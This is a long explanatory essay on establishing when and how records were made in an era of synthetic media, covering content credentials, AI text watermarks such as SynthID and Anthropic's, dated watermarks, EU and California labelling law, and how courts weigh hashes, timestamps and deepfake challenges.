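Ordinary, unsigned metadata are the easiest to abuse. A forger can change the date on an old disaster photograph to make it look current, or make a current picture look old. A checking program that ignores unsigned metadata won't repeat the false date. Young and colleagues worry that California's platform rule, which covers provenance data in any widely adopted format, could lead platforms to show unsigned metadata next to signed credentials. Readers would then have to know which of two official-looking dates to believe.

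Watermark detectors can make mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them. In October Full Fact (2026) reported that politicians had shared five images that Google's detector classed as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The case shows why Young and colleagues want companies to show the public only high-confidence results, though five images can't establish an error rate and a politician's denial isn't proof.

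Following their advice would leave most pictures with no information at all, even though a recovered credential that doesn't quite match could still lead a journalist to the newspaper's original. They propose making these weaker results available to investigators but not showing them in ordinary readers' feeds. This seems right, provided that "investigators" includes small newsrooms and human rights groups as well as the police.

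### A source who wants to stay unknown

Information about where a file came from can endanger the person who made it. Goldman (2025) covered an early report arguing that C2PA put privacy at risk. In August 2026, Techdirt editor Masnick discussed a newer warning from the human rights group WITNESS, which supports transparency rules for AI in general.

WITNESS gives a hypothetical but realistic example of a documentary maker who uses production software that writes Content Credentials because her foreign distributors require it. When she installed the software, she entered her name, email address and country. She later films evidence of wrongdoing at a company and wants to send the footage to reporters anonymously. The software's records could identify her, even though she never used AI.

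C2PA replies that its core standard does not require a name, and that programs can remove sensitive statements from a credential. Google has gone further with the Pixel, using certificates that Lynch and Hanna describe as designed so that nobody can link a group of pictures to one another or to the person who took them. Both measures protect someone who uses a well-designed camera app, but not someone whose editing software attaches account details she entered years ago.

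Someone who needs to stay anonymous could delete the credential before sending her footage, if she knew it was there. The ease of deletion that frustrates fact-checkers would then protect her. But if the software also put a watermark in the footage that points to a stored copy, as a remedy for lost credentials, deleting the credential would no longer protect her. The safest design is to keep identifying details out of the stored copy unless the person deliberately asks to include them, though this would also let some forgers stay anonymous.

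### Who pays and who decides

Brecher reported in *Sony-Kameras können jetzt Echtheit von Fotos verifizieren* that Sony sells photographers proof of authenticity through two subscriptions, which work only with selected cameras. Agencies can afford these more easily than a freelance photographer in a poor country, whose pictures are among those governments most like to dismiss as fake.

Price may matter less over time. Google includes credentials with the Pixel 10 at no extra charge, and California law will require manufacturers to let users add provenance data on cameras, phones and recorders produced for sale in the state from 2028. But older equipment will remain in use for many years after that.

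Control over who counts as a trusted signer is harder to fix with time or money. The standard's backers include Google, Adobe, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, most of which also sell or give away programs that generate pictures. Through C2PA, companies with a commercial interest in the result influence which certificate issuers a validator accepts by default. C2PA publishes its specification and its lists, and a newsroom may add its own signers, but few ordinary readers will ever change the default.

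A strict list could hurt independent tools the most. The camera app ProofMode, for example, grew out of WITNESS's early work with the Guardian Project, a group that makes privacy software. If a validator doesn't recognise such an app's certificate, a reader may see an unknown-signer warning on a genuine picture. A looser list would admit more small signers, including more who can't protect their keys. Young and colleagues lean towards strictness. They want C2PA to make sure that each certificate reflects the product's actual security, and to update its lists whenever a product fails.

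## Can model-generated records be marked and dated when they are made?

A camera's credential helps to show that a picture is genuine. AI companies can mark what their models produce as AI-generated. They have an advantage over any later examiner because they know what made a record, and when, as it is generated.

AI companies can mark pictures and video with both credentials and watermarks. The credential can include a trusted timestamp, and the watermark serves as a backup if the credential is lost. OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to pictures from its DALL-E 3 generator in 2024. Its output now carries signals such as a credential or a SynthID watermark, an invisible mark that Google developed, and OpenAI runs a public web page for checking files. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Nvidia and OpenAI among Google's partners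 on SynthID.

### Text has no file to sign

Text is much harder for the companies to mark. A user pastes a chatbot's answer into an email, a web form or an accounts system as a string of characters, with no file to carry a signature. Many ordinary business records are text of this kind, often only a line or two long.

A mark on text has to sit in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the company's method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often has several equally good candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", it might choose "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number settles the choice, but the watermark uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. Readers see nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can check whether the words match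 the choices it would have produced. Some will match by chance, so the check gives a probability, and it is more reliable on longer text.

A model can't mark text where it has no choice of words, as when it completes the title of Newton's *Principia* or fills in the names, amounts and part numbers on an invoice. Anthropic also expects the signal to be weak in computer code and in a person's writing that Claude has only proofread. The method works best on long, free-form prose such as essays, and worst on the short factual records that auditors most often need to check.

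A detected mark doesn't prove that the model was the author. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a help page, explains that somebody may have used Claude to translate or summarise a document that a person wrote. In early December the page listed 19 models with text watermarks, but six of them may not mark text reliably if a developer changes certain settings.

The watermark gives a rough earliest date for a text's wording, much as the scanner model did for Craig Wright's handwritten note. Anthropic announced the watermark in August 2026, so if a letter dated 2019 carries a strong one, Claude probably chose much of its wording in 2026 or later. The owner may still have a genuine 2019 letter that Claude translated.

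All this depends on keeping the key secret. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, point out that most current watermarks use the same key for marking and detecting, so anyone who holds it can put the mark on text that no model wrote. A forger could use that to discredit a genuine memo. This is a good reason for companies to run the detector themselves and control who may use it. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, and the company lists regulators, law enforcement, the media and independent researchers among those eligible to use it.

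### Providers' own logs

A provider could also log each answer its model writes, with the time to the second. PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a law firm's note on the European Union's code of practice, describes logs as better suited to text than to pictures but not sufficient on their own.

A provider that logs only a hash of each answer protects its users' privacy, but changing one comma in an answer breaks the match. Logging the full text lets the provider recognise edited copies, but requires keeping a copy of its users' correspondence. Either way, the provider could alter its own log unless it timestamped the whole log every evening, as Haber and Stornetta advised companies to do.

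### A watermark that carries the time

*TimeMark* (April 2026) proposes to put the date into the words. The researchers had copyright disputes in mind, where two people may hold similar AI-written texts and a court needs to know which came first. Writing the time directly into a watermark would leave a repeating pattern that a forger could learn to imitate, and the provider itself could write any date it liked. So they made the date depend on which secret key fits the text:

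1. The system divides time into windows, for example of one minute, and gives each window its own key. Each key is a hash of the one before, so nobody can work back from today's key to yesterday's. The provider may use only the current key. A tamper-resistant device under a regulator's supervision keeps them all.
2. For each answer, the system draws a new random number of 10 binary digits, or bits. It stretches this to 63 bits with an error-correcting code, which can recover the number even if 13 of the 63 bits come out wrong.
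3. Before each token, the system uses the key and the text so far to split the model's vocabulary into two halves. It then favours one half to record a 1 and the other to record a 0. For the first 315 tokens, the split also depends on the random number.
4. To date a disputed text, an examiner tries the key of every window in the disputed period. With each key, the examiner reads the random number from the later part of the text and uses it to check the opening. If at least 65% of the opening tokens fall in the expected half, the text gets that window's date. A wrong key should give about 50%.

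The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, using 20 prompts for creative writing and reports. In each of 800 trials, they generated one text with the watermark and one without, each at least 945 tokens long (roughly 700 words). They tried five keys on every text, the right one and its neighbours. All 800 marked texts got the correct date, and no unmarked text got a date.

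The result is strong for the conditions tested, but the paper's claim of perfect accuracy goes too far. The theory predicted that about 92% of the opening tokens would match in a marked text, and the measured average was 77%, much closer to the 65% threshold. The test also used only five keys, far fewer than a real dispute would need. By the paper's calculation, a wrong key passes by accident about once in 21 million tries. If every minute had its own key, a year would need 525,600 keys, and an unmarked text would have about a 2.5% chance of matching at least one. Few disputes depend on the exact minute, and hourly keys would cut that chance to about 0.04%.

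Editing is a bigger obstacle. Each split depends on all the preceding text, so if somebody changes a word in the first sentence, the examiner can't reconstruct the later splits. Anthropic's watermark depends only on the few words before each choice, so an edit damages only the part of the watermark near it. *TimeMark* acknowledges that its method needs long, unaltered text, which rules out most records that a person corrects before filing.

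The protection against a dishonest provider is also partial. It depends on audits to confirm that the provider deletes each key after use, because a company that kept a key from 2026 could still write texts "from 2026" in 2030. The chain of keys doesn't prevent postdating either, since each key is a hash of the one before it and the provider can compute future keys in advance. Backdating is the greater danger when the question is whether a text is as old as its date.

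### Counting AI text across a whole collection

Susser and colleagues argue that a weak watermark signal is more useful for measuring how much AI content a whole system contains than for judging individual texts. They compare this to testing a town's wastewater for a disease instead of testing each resident. A weak signal is poor evidence against one student or author, especially when the person reading the result mistakes a 68% likelihood for proof.

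An invented example shows why this works. A detector finds the watermark in 60% of marked reports and wrongly reports one in 1% of the others. Somebody runs it on 10,000 reports and it flags 1,870. If *s* is the share written by the model, then

0.60*s* + 0.01(1 − *s*) = 0.187

which gives *s* = 0.30, or 3,000 reports. The total is right even though the detector missed 1,200 of the model's reports and wrongly flagged 70 others.

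The calculation needs accurate error rates. Susser and colleagues say that watermark detection is largely calibrated by construction, because the provider controls both the watermarking and the detection. This is fair for the false alarm rate, which the provider can work out in advance, but the miss rate also depends on how heavily people edit the text, which the provider doesn't control. If editing had cut the detection rate from 60% to 30%, the same 1,870 flags would mean that the model wrote 61% of the reports.

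People would also have less reason to remove marks if nobody used them to punish individuals. A university that learned how much of its students' work came from AI could change its assignments without accusing anyone. Text from models that people run on their own computers would still go undetected, though Susser and colleagues expect a few large providers to account for most of the output. An archive that received a ministry's letters from 2027 could tell historians roughly how many were written by a model that marks its output, but not which ones.

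### The legal duties in December 2026

Several of the dates for labelling laws moved during 2025 and 2026, so older guides are often wrong.

| In force from | Who must act | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 August 2026 | EU: providers of newly launched AI systems | Mark output so that machines can recognise it |
| 2 August 2026 | EU: organisations that publish deepfakes or AI text on matters of public interest | Label it visibly |
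| August 2026 | California: large providers | Embed marks in pictures, video and audio |
| 2 December 2026 | EU: providers of systems launched before August | Mark output, as above |
| 2 February 2027 | EU: providers that signed the code of practice | Make watermark detection work across companies |

The EU duties come from Article 50 of its AI Act. On 16 June, the European Parliament (2026) approved the amending regulation, which gave older systems four extra months to comply. On 2 December, *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技, reported that the duties now covered those systems too. Companies that ignore them risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU was still drafting common technical standards.

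California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires embedded marks to include the time of creation where feasible, but it doesn't cover text. Susser and colleagues give its start date as January 2026, but the state postponed it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg wrote in August that the rules had taken effect that week.

The EU's code of practice gives companies one way to comply, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. The law requires marks to be effective, reliable, robust and usable across systems, and Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that no single technique can yet meet all four requirements. The code therefore generally calls for two kinds of mark. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that metadata must carry a signature and a timestamp, but that plain text needs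 only a watermark because it can't carry metadata. Text of under 200 tokens needs no mark. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, explained this exemption by saying that watermarks harm the quality of writing only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

The Commission's final guidelines exempt much of what a business writes. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the exemptions cover translations, source code, short outputs and messages between machines. They also cover some internal business output, if the organisation doesn't intend to share it, uses the system in a controlled setting and guards against misuse. Exempting internal output is reasonable for a rule meant to protect the public from deception, but it leaves out some of the records most likely to become evidence, because lawsuits often depend on internal documents that nobody meant to share. Some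 of these records will carry a watermark anyway, because Anthropic marks all text from its supported models.

The guidelines also exempt deepfake pictures made before 2 August 2026 from labelling, whereas for text the need for a label depends on the publication date. A publisher could therefore use a trusted timestamp from July 2026 to prove that a picture is exempt.

### The first draft of a police report

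Police reports are a hard case for watermarks because an officer edits the model's text before signing it. Draft One, a program from the police-equipment company Axon, writes a first draft from the audio of an officer's body camera. The officer corrects the draft, adds what is missing and pastes it into the department's records system.

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported that Axon's Draft One did not keep the model's version of a police report after the officer closed the window, so nobody could tell afterwards which sentences the model had written. Axon designed it this way, partly to spare police and prosecutors extra disclosure work. If the report contained an error, a defence lawyer would want the model's version to help establish whether the officer remembered the event wrongly or failed to correct a program that had misheard the recording.

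California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, relies on record-keeping rather than detection. Police reports written wholly or partly with AI must disclose its use, and the officer must sign to confirm having reviewed the report. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail of who used the AI program and which recordings the program worked from. US federal agencies, by contrast, may discard some intermediate AI records under the National Archives memo of August 2026.

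A saved draft is more useful than a watermark here. A lawyer can compare it with the signed report to see every word the officer changed, and can check both against the recording. The comparison can't show whether the officer read the unchanged sentences. Since the department may be a party to the dispute, it should also timestamp each draft as the program produces it.

### Receipts and invoices

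An employee can use an image generator to fake a photograph of a receipt and claim for a dinner that never took place. The image may carry a content credential and a watermark if the generator's maker adds them. An accounts department that checks for both will catch careless forgers, but not those who use a generator that adds neither.

An invoice that arrives as typed text is even harder to mark, because it is short and nearly every word is a name, a number or a standard phrase, which leaves almost no room for a watermark. The code's 200-token threshold would also exempt many invoices from marking. A mark could also mislead, because an honest supplier may have used AI to translate a genuine bill.

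For both receipts and invoices, the accounts department does better to look for evidence of the payment or the delivery. If an employee claims to have used a company card, the card issuer's records can show whether the payment was made, as the bank's records did for Craig Wright's invented payment. A supplier's invoice should match an order and a delivery note that other people wrote at the time. For a cash receipt from a café that keeps no records, the department has only the employee's word that the payment was made.

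## How do courts weigh hashes, timestamps and credentials?

If a dispute over a café receipt reaches court, the judge has to distinguish admissibility, which is whether the jury may see the receipt, from weight, which is how much it proves. Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low bar for admission. The party offering an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that it is what the party claims, and the judge need not be convinced. In *COPA v Wright*, which a judge heard without a jury, Craig Wright's documents were before the court but did not help his case.

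### Certificates in place of witnesses

A party usually satisfies Rule 901 with a witness ("I took this photograph") or with distinctive features of the item itself. Under the rule's provision for old records, a document also qualifies if it is at least 20 years old, was found where a genuine one would probably be, and raises no suspicion by its appearance. The papers planted at Kew met the condition about location. For a digital file said to date from 2005, the age is hard to prove.

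Rule 902 lists items that need no live witness. Two entries added in 2017 cover most of the evidence in the earlier sections:

- Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates. A qualified person certifies in writing that the system produces an accurate result.
- Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. A qualified person certifies that the copy is exact, normally because its hash matches the original's.

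The party must give the other side notice and a chance to challenge the certificate.

Suppose the photo agency sues a magazine that called its strike photograph an AI fake. An engineer who knows the time-stamping authority's system could certify the 2015 token under Rule 902(13). A technician could certify under Rule 902(14) that the exhibit has the same hash as the file on the agency's server. The court could then admit both without either person travelling to the trial.

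These certificates would not show that the photographer took the picture in 2014 or that the people in it were on strike. According to the rule-makers' note on Rule 902(13), quoted by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a certificate "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". Similarly, a defendant can accept that a copy of a hard drive is exact and still deny having put the files there.

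A Content Credential is harder to certify than a hash, because someone has to vouch for the camera as well as the calculation. On 30 August 2025, for example, a Nikon engineer could have certified in good faith, but wrongly, that the Z6III signed only pictures it had taken.

### Archived web pages

A printout from the Wayback Machine raises the same problem, since somebody has to explain how the software captured the page. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), a federal appeals court in New York accepted archived pages after the Internet Archive's office manager testified about how the system works. In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), an appeals court in New Orleans held that a trial judge should not have accepted an archived page without such support. The judge had treated the Archive as a source that nobody could reasonably question.

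The Archive supplies a standard affidavit, so its staff seldom have to appear in court. According to the affidavit, the date on a capture applies to the page's main file, not to the pictures linked to it.

archive.today's anonymous operator can't offer an equivalent without giving up the anonymity. A party relying on one of its snapshots would need other support, such as a witness who saw the original page or a matching copy elsewhere.

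### Legal presumptions in Europe and China

European Union law goes further than Rule 902. Under Article 41 of the eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic signatures and related services, a "qualified" timestamp carries a presumption that its date and time are accurate and that the data have not changed. A qualified timestamp comes from a provider approved by a national supervisor, and every member state must recognise it. A party who disputes one must bring evidence against it, whereas a US certificate only gets the timestamp admitted, and the jury may still give it little weight.

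Other timestamps get no such presumption, but a court may not refuse one merely because it is electronic or unqualified. The owner of an OpenTimestamps proof would have to explain to the judge why it works, perhaps through an expert. A 2024 amendment created a similar presumption for the order and integrity of records in qualified electronic ledgers, but approved providers must run those ledgers, and Bitcoin has no provider that could be approved.

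The presumption covers the date and the integrity of the data. If a forger gets a qualified stamp for a deepfake today, EU law presumes, correctly, that the deepfake existed today. The presumption may become easier to rebut as the cryptography ages, since an opponent in 2040 could produce evidence that forgers had been able to calculate the authority's key.

Chinese courts were early to accept blockchain records. In 2018 the Hangzhou Internet Court, which handles online disputes, heard a copyright claim over an article on a website. The claimant had used an outside service to capture the page and its source code, and the service had put a hash of the capture on two public blockchains, including Bitcoin's. Before accepting the capture, the court examined whether the service was independent of the parties, how it had made the capture and whether the hashes matched.

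The Supreme People's Court endorsed such evidence for internet courts later that year, and in 2021 it issued rules for online litigation in courts generally. If the data match the blockchain record, a court may find that they haven't been changed since they were recorded, unless there is contrary evidence. If a party gives a reason to think the data were already false when they were recorded, the court must examine where they came from and how they were made and stored. The rules are right to treat a match as evidence only about changes after recording, and ARCHANGEL's designers accepted the same limit.

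Some American states have presumptions too. A Vermont law presumes that a blockchain record's date is accurate, but explicitly not that its contents are true.

### Saying that a genuine recording is fake

Courts also face parties who call genuine evidence a forgery. In *Huang v. Tesla*, the family of a driver who died in 2018 while using Tesla's Autopilot system wanted to question its chief executive, Elon Musk, about recorded statements on Autopilot's safety. Tesla's lawyers argued that the recordings might be deepfakes because Musk is famous. According to *Navigating Deepfakes in Litigation, Arbitration, and Mediation* (Ferraro, Avsec and colleagues, 2026), the judge called this argument "deeply troubling" because it would let prominent executives disavow anything they had said in public.

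The judge tentatively ruled that Musk should answer questions under oath for up to three hours, including on whether he had made the statements. This was sensible because Musk was alive and available. Dates would also have helped, because one of the statements came from a public conference in 2016, before the first face-swapped videos appeared. If YouTube's records or an independent copy showed that the video was online in 2016, Tesla would have had to suggest that it was forged with a tool nobody knew about.

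*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes a harder case, *State v. Amyda*, before Iowa's Supreme Court. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. The police never recovered the recording device and could not establish the file's history, so the prosecution had no original, no hash from the time and no chain of custody. The woman recognised her bedroom, clothing and body, and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand.

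The court held that her testimony was enough to admit the video under Iowa's version of Rule 901. The defence had pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The decision is right, given how little the rule requires. Her testimony would carry less weight against a forger who had photographs of the room and of the defendant's hand, but nobody had given the court a reason to think such a forger existed.

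*What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports guidance that judges should neither accept a deepfake claim just because the technology exists nor dismiss it without consideration. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had altered police body-camera footage.

Lawyers can also raise doubts about a recording in front of the jury, after the judge has admitted it. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal judge in New York set aside a defence verdict because the defence lawyer had told jurors, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

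### A draft rule for suspected deepfakes

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the US federal rules, has a working text, Rule 901(c), for disputes of this kind. It has two steps:

1. The party who calls an item an AI fabrication must produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is one.
2. If that party succeeds, the court admits the item only if the party offering it shows that it is more likely than not authentic.

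Step 1 would have stopped the objection in *Amyda*. Step 2 is much harder to satisfy than the present rule. According to the draft's explanatory note, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough, because someone who was there can still mistake a good fake for the real thing. The draft rule would also apply to items with a Rule 902 certificate.

The 2015 token would probably be enough for the strike photograph to pass the second step. With only the 2024 token, the agency would need its job book, an old newspaper or the photographer.

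Step 2 could also exclude genuine evidence. Suppose the defendant in *Amyda* had shown that an acquaintance with a grudge had been using video generators. Without the device or file history, the prosecution might have been unable to meet the higher standard even if the video was real. Victims seldom control the phone that recorded them, so they often have the least evidence of provenance.

The case for acting starts with doubts about how well people can spot fakes. A new law-review article argues that the current system assumes judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic well enough, or at least know when they can't (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026)). Pavão's volunteers did little better than guess, which suggests that this assumption is optimistic. Delfino (2025), a law professor who proposed an earlier version of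 the rule, argued that witnesses and metadata, the usual checks, may also miss AI manipulation.

The case for waiting is that few courts have met the problem. The research arm of the federal courts surveyed judges in January 2026, and 931 (45%) replied. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that only 15 of them said a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake, and most of those had seen it once. The survey could count only forgeries that somebody had noticed. One judge described a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, and a person was indicted on it. Nobody has established whether AI made the material, but the judge in that case would have had no deepfake challenge to report.

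Because of the survey, the committee decided not to propose the rule yet but to keep a text ready. It opened its meeting in Boston on 15 October with a panel of experts. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson of OpenAI did not expect any scientific method to exist for detecting AI images, and that Devin Norder of Meta thought people could not tell the latest synthetic media from the real thing. Both have worked on Content Credentials and know the subject well, but their companies would gain if courts came to rely on such labels.

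Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, has suggested listing facts that could support a challenge, including missing or odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file, gaps in custody and the other side's known use of AI tools. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight facts concern what a person can see or hear in the item. Missing metadata alone should not trigger the higher standard, because genuine files often lose their metadata online.

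Delay matters because the process is slow. If the committee approved a text for publication in May 2027, it would take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, after the usual public comment and review by the Supreme Court and Congress.

### Rule 707 and evidence that is openly AI-made

A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers output that everyone agrees came from a machine, such as a face-recognition match. An expert who relies on such a match has to show that the method is reliable, but a police officer who only ran the software might not have to. The rule would close this gap by applying the tests for expert evidence to the output itself.

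The proposal matters because courts may be asked to accept a program's finding that a photograph is synthetic. The rule would probably cover a printout of a detector's score, which is a prediction, but not a hash comparison, which isn't. Watermark detectors report a probability, so they fall somewhere between the two.

The committee took comments on a version of the rule from August 2025 to February 2026 and received more than 70 written responses. Critics especially disliked the phrase "machine-generated evidence". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, pointed out that the phrase, taken literally, covers a computer printout. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. On the other side, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association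 told the committee that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

The May 2026 redraft addressed the main complaint by replacing "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence". It normally requires an expert, but lets a court accept other proof, such as independent validation tests, in exceptional circumstances. The committee then decided against publishing it, and in June the committee above it sent the proposal back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. As of early December 2026, neither rule is in force or out for public comment.

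States can move faster. A 2025 Louisiana law requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. This is cheaper than a hearing with experts, but a duty on lawyers would not have covered the plaintiffs who filed the deepfakes in *Mendones*, because they had no lawyer. In January 2025, Utah's rules committee had AI amendments on its agenda that were modelled on the federal proposals (Utah Supreme Court Rules of Evidence Committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2025)).

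### Turning provenance into a score

None of these rules tells a judge how strong a credential or watermark is. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, try to supply a number. They combine three kinds of evidence: a Content Credential, a watermark and an attestation, which is a cryptographic proof that a particular AI model made the file. Each gets a score from 0 to 1. For a domestic court, the weights are 0.60 for the credential (*c*), 0.30 for the watermark (*w*) and 0.10 for the attestation (*a*):

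*L* = 1 − (1 − 0.60*c*)(1 − 0.30*w*)(1 − 0.10*a*)

The method then converts *L* into a likelihood ratio, *L*/(1 − *L*). A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The researchers propose that a ratio of at least 10 be enough to admit an item under Rule 901.

They tested credentials and three watermarks on 12,000 AI-generated items, split equally between pictures, audio and video, and put copies through six kinds of alteration. The detectors' settings allowed one false alarm per thousand genuine items. These are the shares of marked items that each method still recognised:

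| What happened to the file | Credential | Best single watermark | Combined system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Cropped, recompressed or re-encoded | 0% | 86.2% | 92.1% |
| Regenerated by another AI model | 0% | 67.1% | 78.4% |
| Attacked to remove the watermark | 0% | 24.3% | 41.3% |

Video fared worst, at 37.6% after the removal attacks. The researchers conclude that the combined system supports admission in every case except the last, which they call contestable.

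Neither of the paper's two ways of calculating the likelihood ratio produces the pattern it reports. Under its formula, three perfect scores make *L* equal to 1 − (0.40 × 0.70 × 0.90), or 0.748, and the likelihood ratio is about 3. No item could reach 10, so the method as published would reject everything. Elsewhere the paper divides the detection rate by the false alarm rate. For the removal attacks, that gives 0.413/0.001, or 413, which would pass easily.

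The meaning of the score is a bigger problem for courts. Every marked item in the test was AI-made, so the detection rates measure how well a mark can prove that a file came from a generator. In most disputes, the party offering a recording wants to prove that it did not. A generator's watermark in the *Amyda* video would have been strong evidence for the defence, yet in the formula it raises the score for "authentic provenance". The method would also exclude an ordinary phone recording with no marks, which scores zero, although the Iowa court had good reason to admit one.

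The data raise doubts too. Half the items came from Suno v4, Veo 2 and Sora, which their makers offer as online services without releasing the models. Two of the watermarks work by controlling the random noise a model starts from, and it is hard to see how outsiders could have done that in those services.

The formula also treats the three kinds of evidence as independent, but one company may well issue all three, so one dishonest employee could fake them all. The researchers left stolen signing keys out of their measurements, and Nikon's camera showed that a forger may not need to steal a key.

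The proposed threshold is the researchers' own starting point, and no court uses it. The effect of a ratio of 10 depends on how likely the claim was before anyone checked the file. If a judge thought the claim had a 50% chance of being true, the probability rises to 91%, but if the judge thought it had a 1% chance, it rises only to about 9%. Rule 901 has no such calculation, and jurors would need an expert to explain it.

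The zeros in the credential column are the most useful finding for a lawyer. A party who expects a dispute should ask for the original file early, before the owner replaces the phone or a platform deletes the upload.

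## What would be needed once any record could be synthetic?

When Tesla's lawyers suggested that Elon Musk's recorded statements might be deepfakes, a judge could order him to answer questions under oath. Most disputes about recordings never reach a judge. Anyone can quickly call a genuine video fake, but a journalist may need days to show that it is real.

### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit people gain by dismissing true and damaging information as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five survey experiments run with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

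Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most read about it, and some watched the video. In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no response or a rebuttal the researchers had written. One version of the rebuttal stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

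Among people who had read about the scandal, the first rebuttal raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21, which are small to medium effects by the standards of political psychology. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a rebuttal. Supporters of the other party also became less opposed. The false claims worked better than silence or an apology, and at least as well as a plain denial. Politicians therefore probably got part of this benefit long before deepfakes.

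Video was much harder to explain away. In three of four tests, the rebuttals had no significant effect on people who had watched the politician speak. In the other, run just after the 2022 elections, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. These results are reassuring, but the experiments ended before the public could generate convincing video from a written description. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first video experiment to 8% in the second. Researchers would need to repeat the tests now to know whether video still has this advantage.

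Schiff and colleagues also expected the false claims to reduce trust in the media, but found that they didn't. Only 23% to 33% of participants who saw no rebuttal trusted the media, so there was little trust to lose. In another experiment, fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain, which is a good reason to want evidence that fact-checkers can use quickly.

Doubt can also arise when nobody is lying. In early 2026 Donald Trump posted a photograph of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, in handcuffs. According to Adam Rose, a Starling Lab fellow writing for Poynter, journalists hesitated over it because earlier posts had included AI-altered pictures. The New York Times found that detection tools were little help, and real deepfakes of Maduro were also circulating. Weeks later, after federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, a video surfaced of an earlier encounter between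 him and federal officers. Many people replying online insisted it was AI-generated.

Some propagandists may want people to doubt genuine records. Ukrinform's *Новою метою дезінформації стала «когнітивна ерозія»* (2026) reported one expert's view that hostile operations increasingly aim for "cognitive erosion" rather than trying to persuade people of anything in particular. This is hard to measure, but such a campaign would succeed whenever people dismissed a genuine video.

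### Early stamps and spare copies

The strike photograph's 2024 stamp was of little use because it came ten years late. Stamping a record at capture or, if that isn't possible, on the day an archive or newsroom receives it avoids this delay. An immediate stamp can't show that a new video wasn't made with AI, but it lets others detect whether someone later changed the file to suit an argument.

Any single timestamp can fail, so *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services* (Fassbender, 2026) allows a system to combine a signed token with a Bitcoin timestamp. The paper is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards.

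The proofs and the record itself need spare copies too. The loss of the page with the 2017 timestamps for the Internet Archive's collections showed how much can depend on one website.

### Public logs

A public append-only log is a list to which its operator can add entries but never change or remove them unnoticed. One would have given outsiders the hashes they lacked for archive.today's snapshots. The IETF's design for one is SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). Its authors had goods and software in mind, but it works for any file:

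1. Somebody who made a file, or vouches for it, signs a statement about it.
2. An operator called a transparency service adds the statement to its log.
3. The service returns a receipt, which is a short cryptographic proof that the statement is in the log.
4. Anyone can check the receipt. A further proof can show that today's log still contains everything in an earlier version.

The web already relies on a similar arrangement. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has rejected newly issued website certificates that lack proof of logging. The logs give a site's real owner a chance to notice when an issuer certifies an impostor, though they don't prevent it.

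A log can also help in the case of the man who wrote two versions of a chat and timestamped both. If he had to log each version under his own name, his colleague could find the other one, but the log wouldn't help her if he could use different names.

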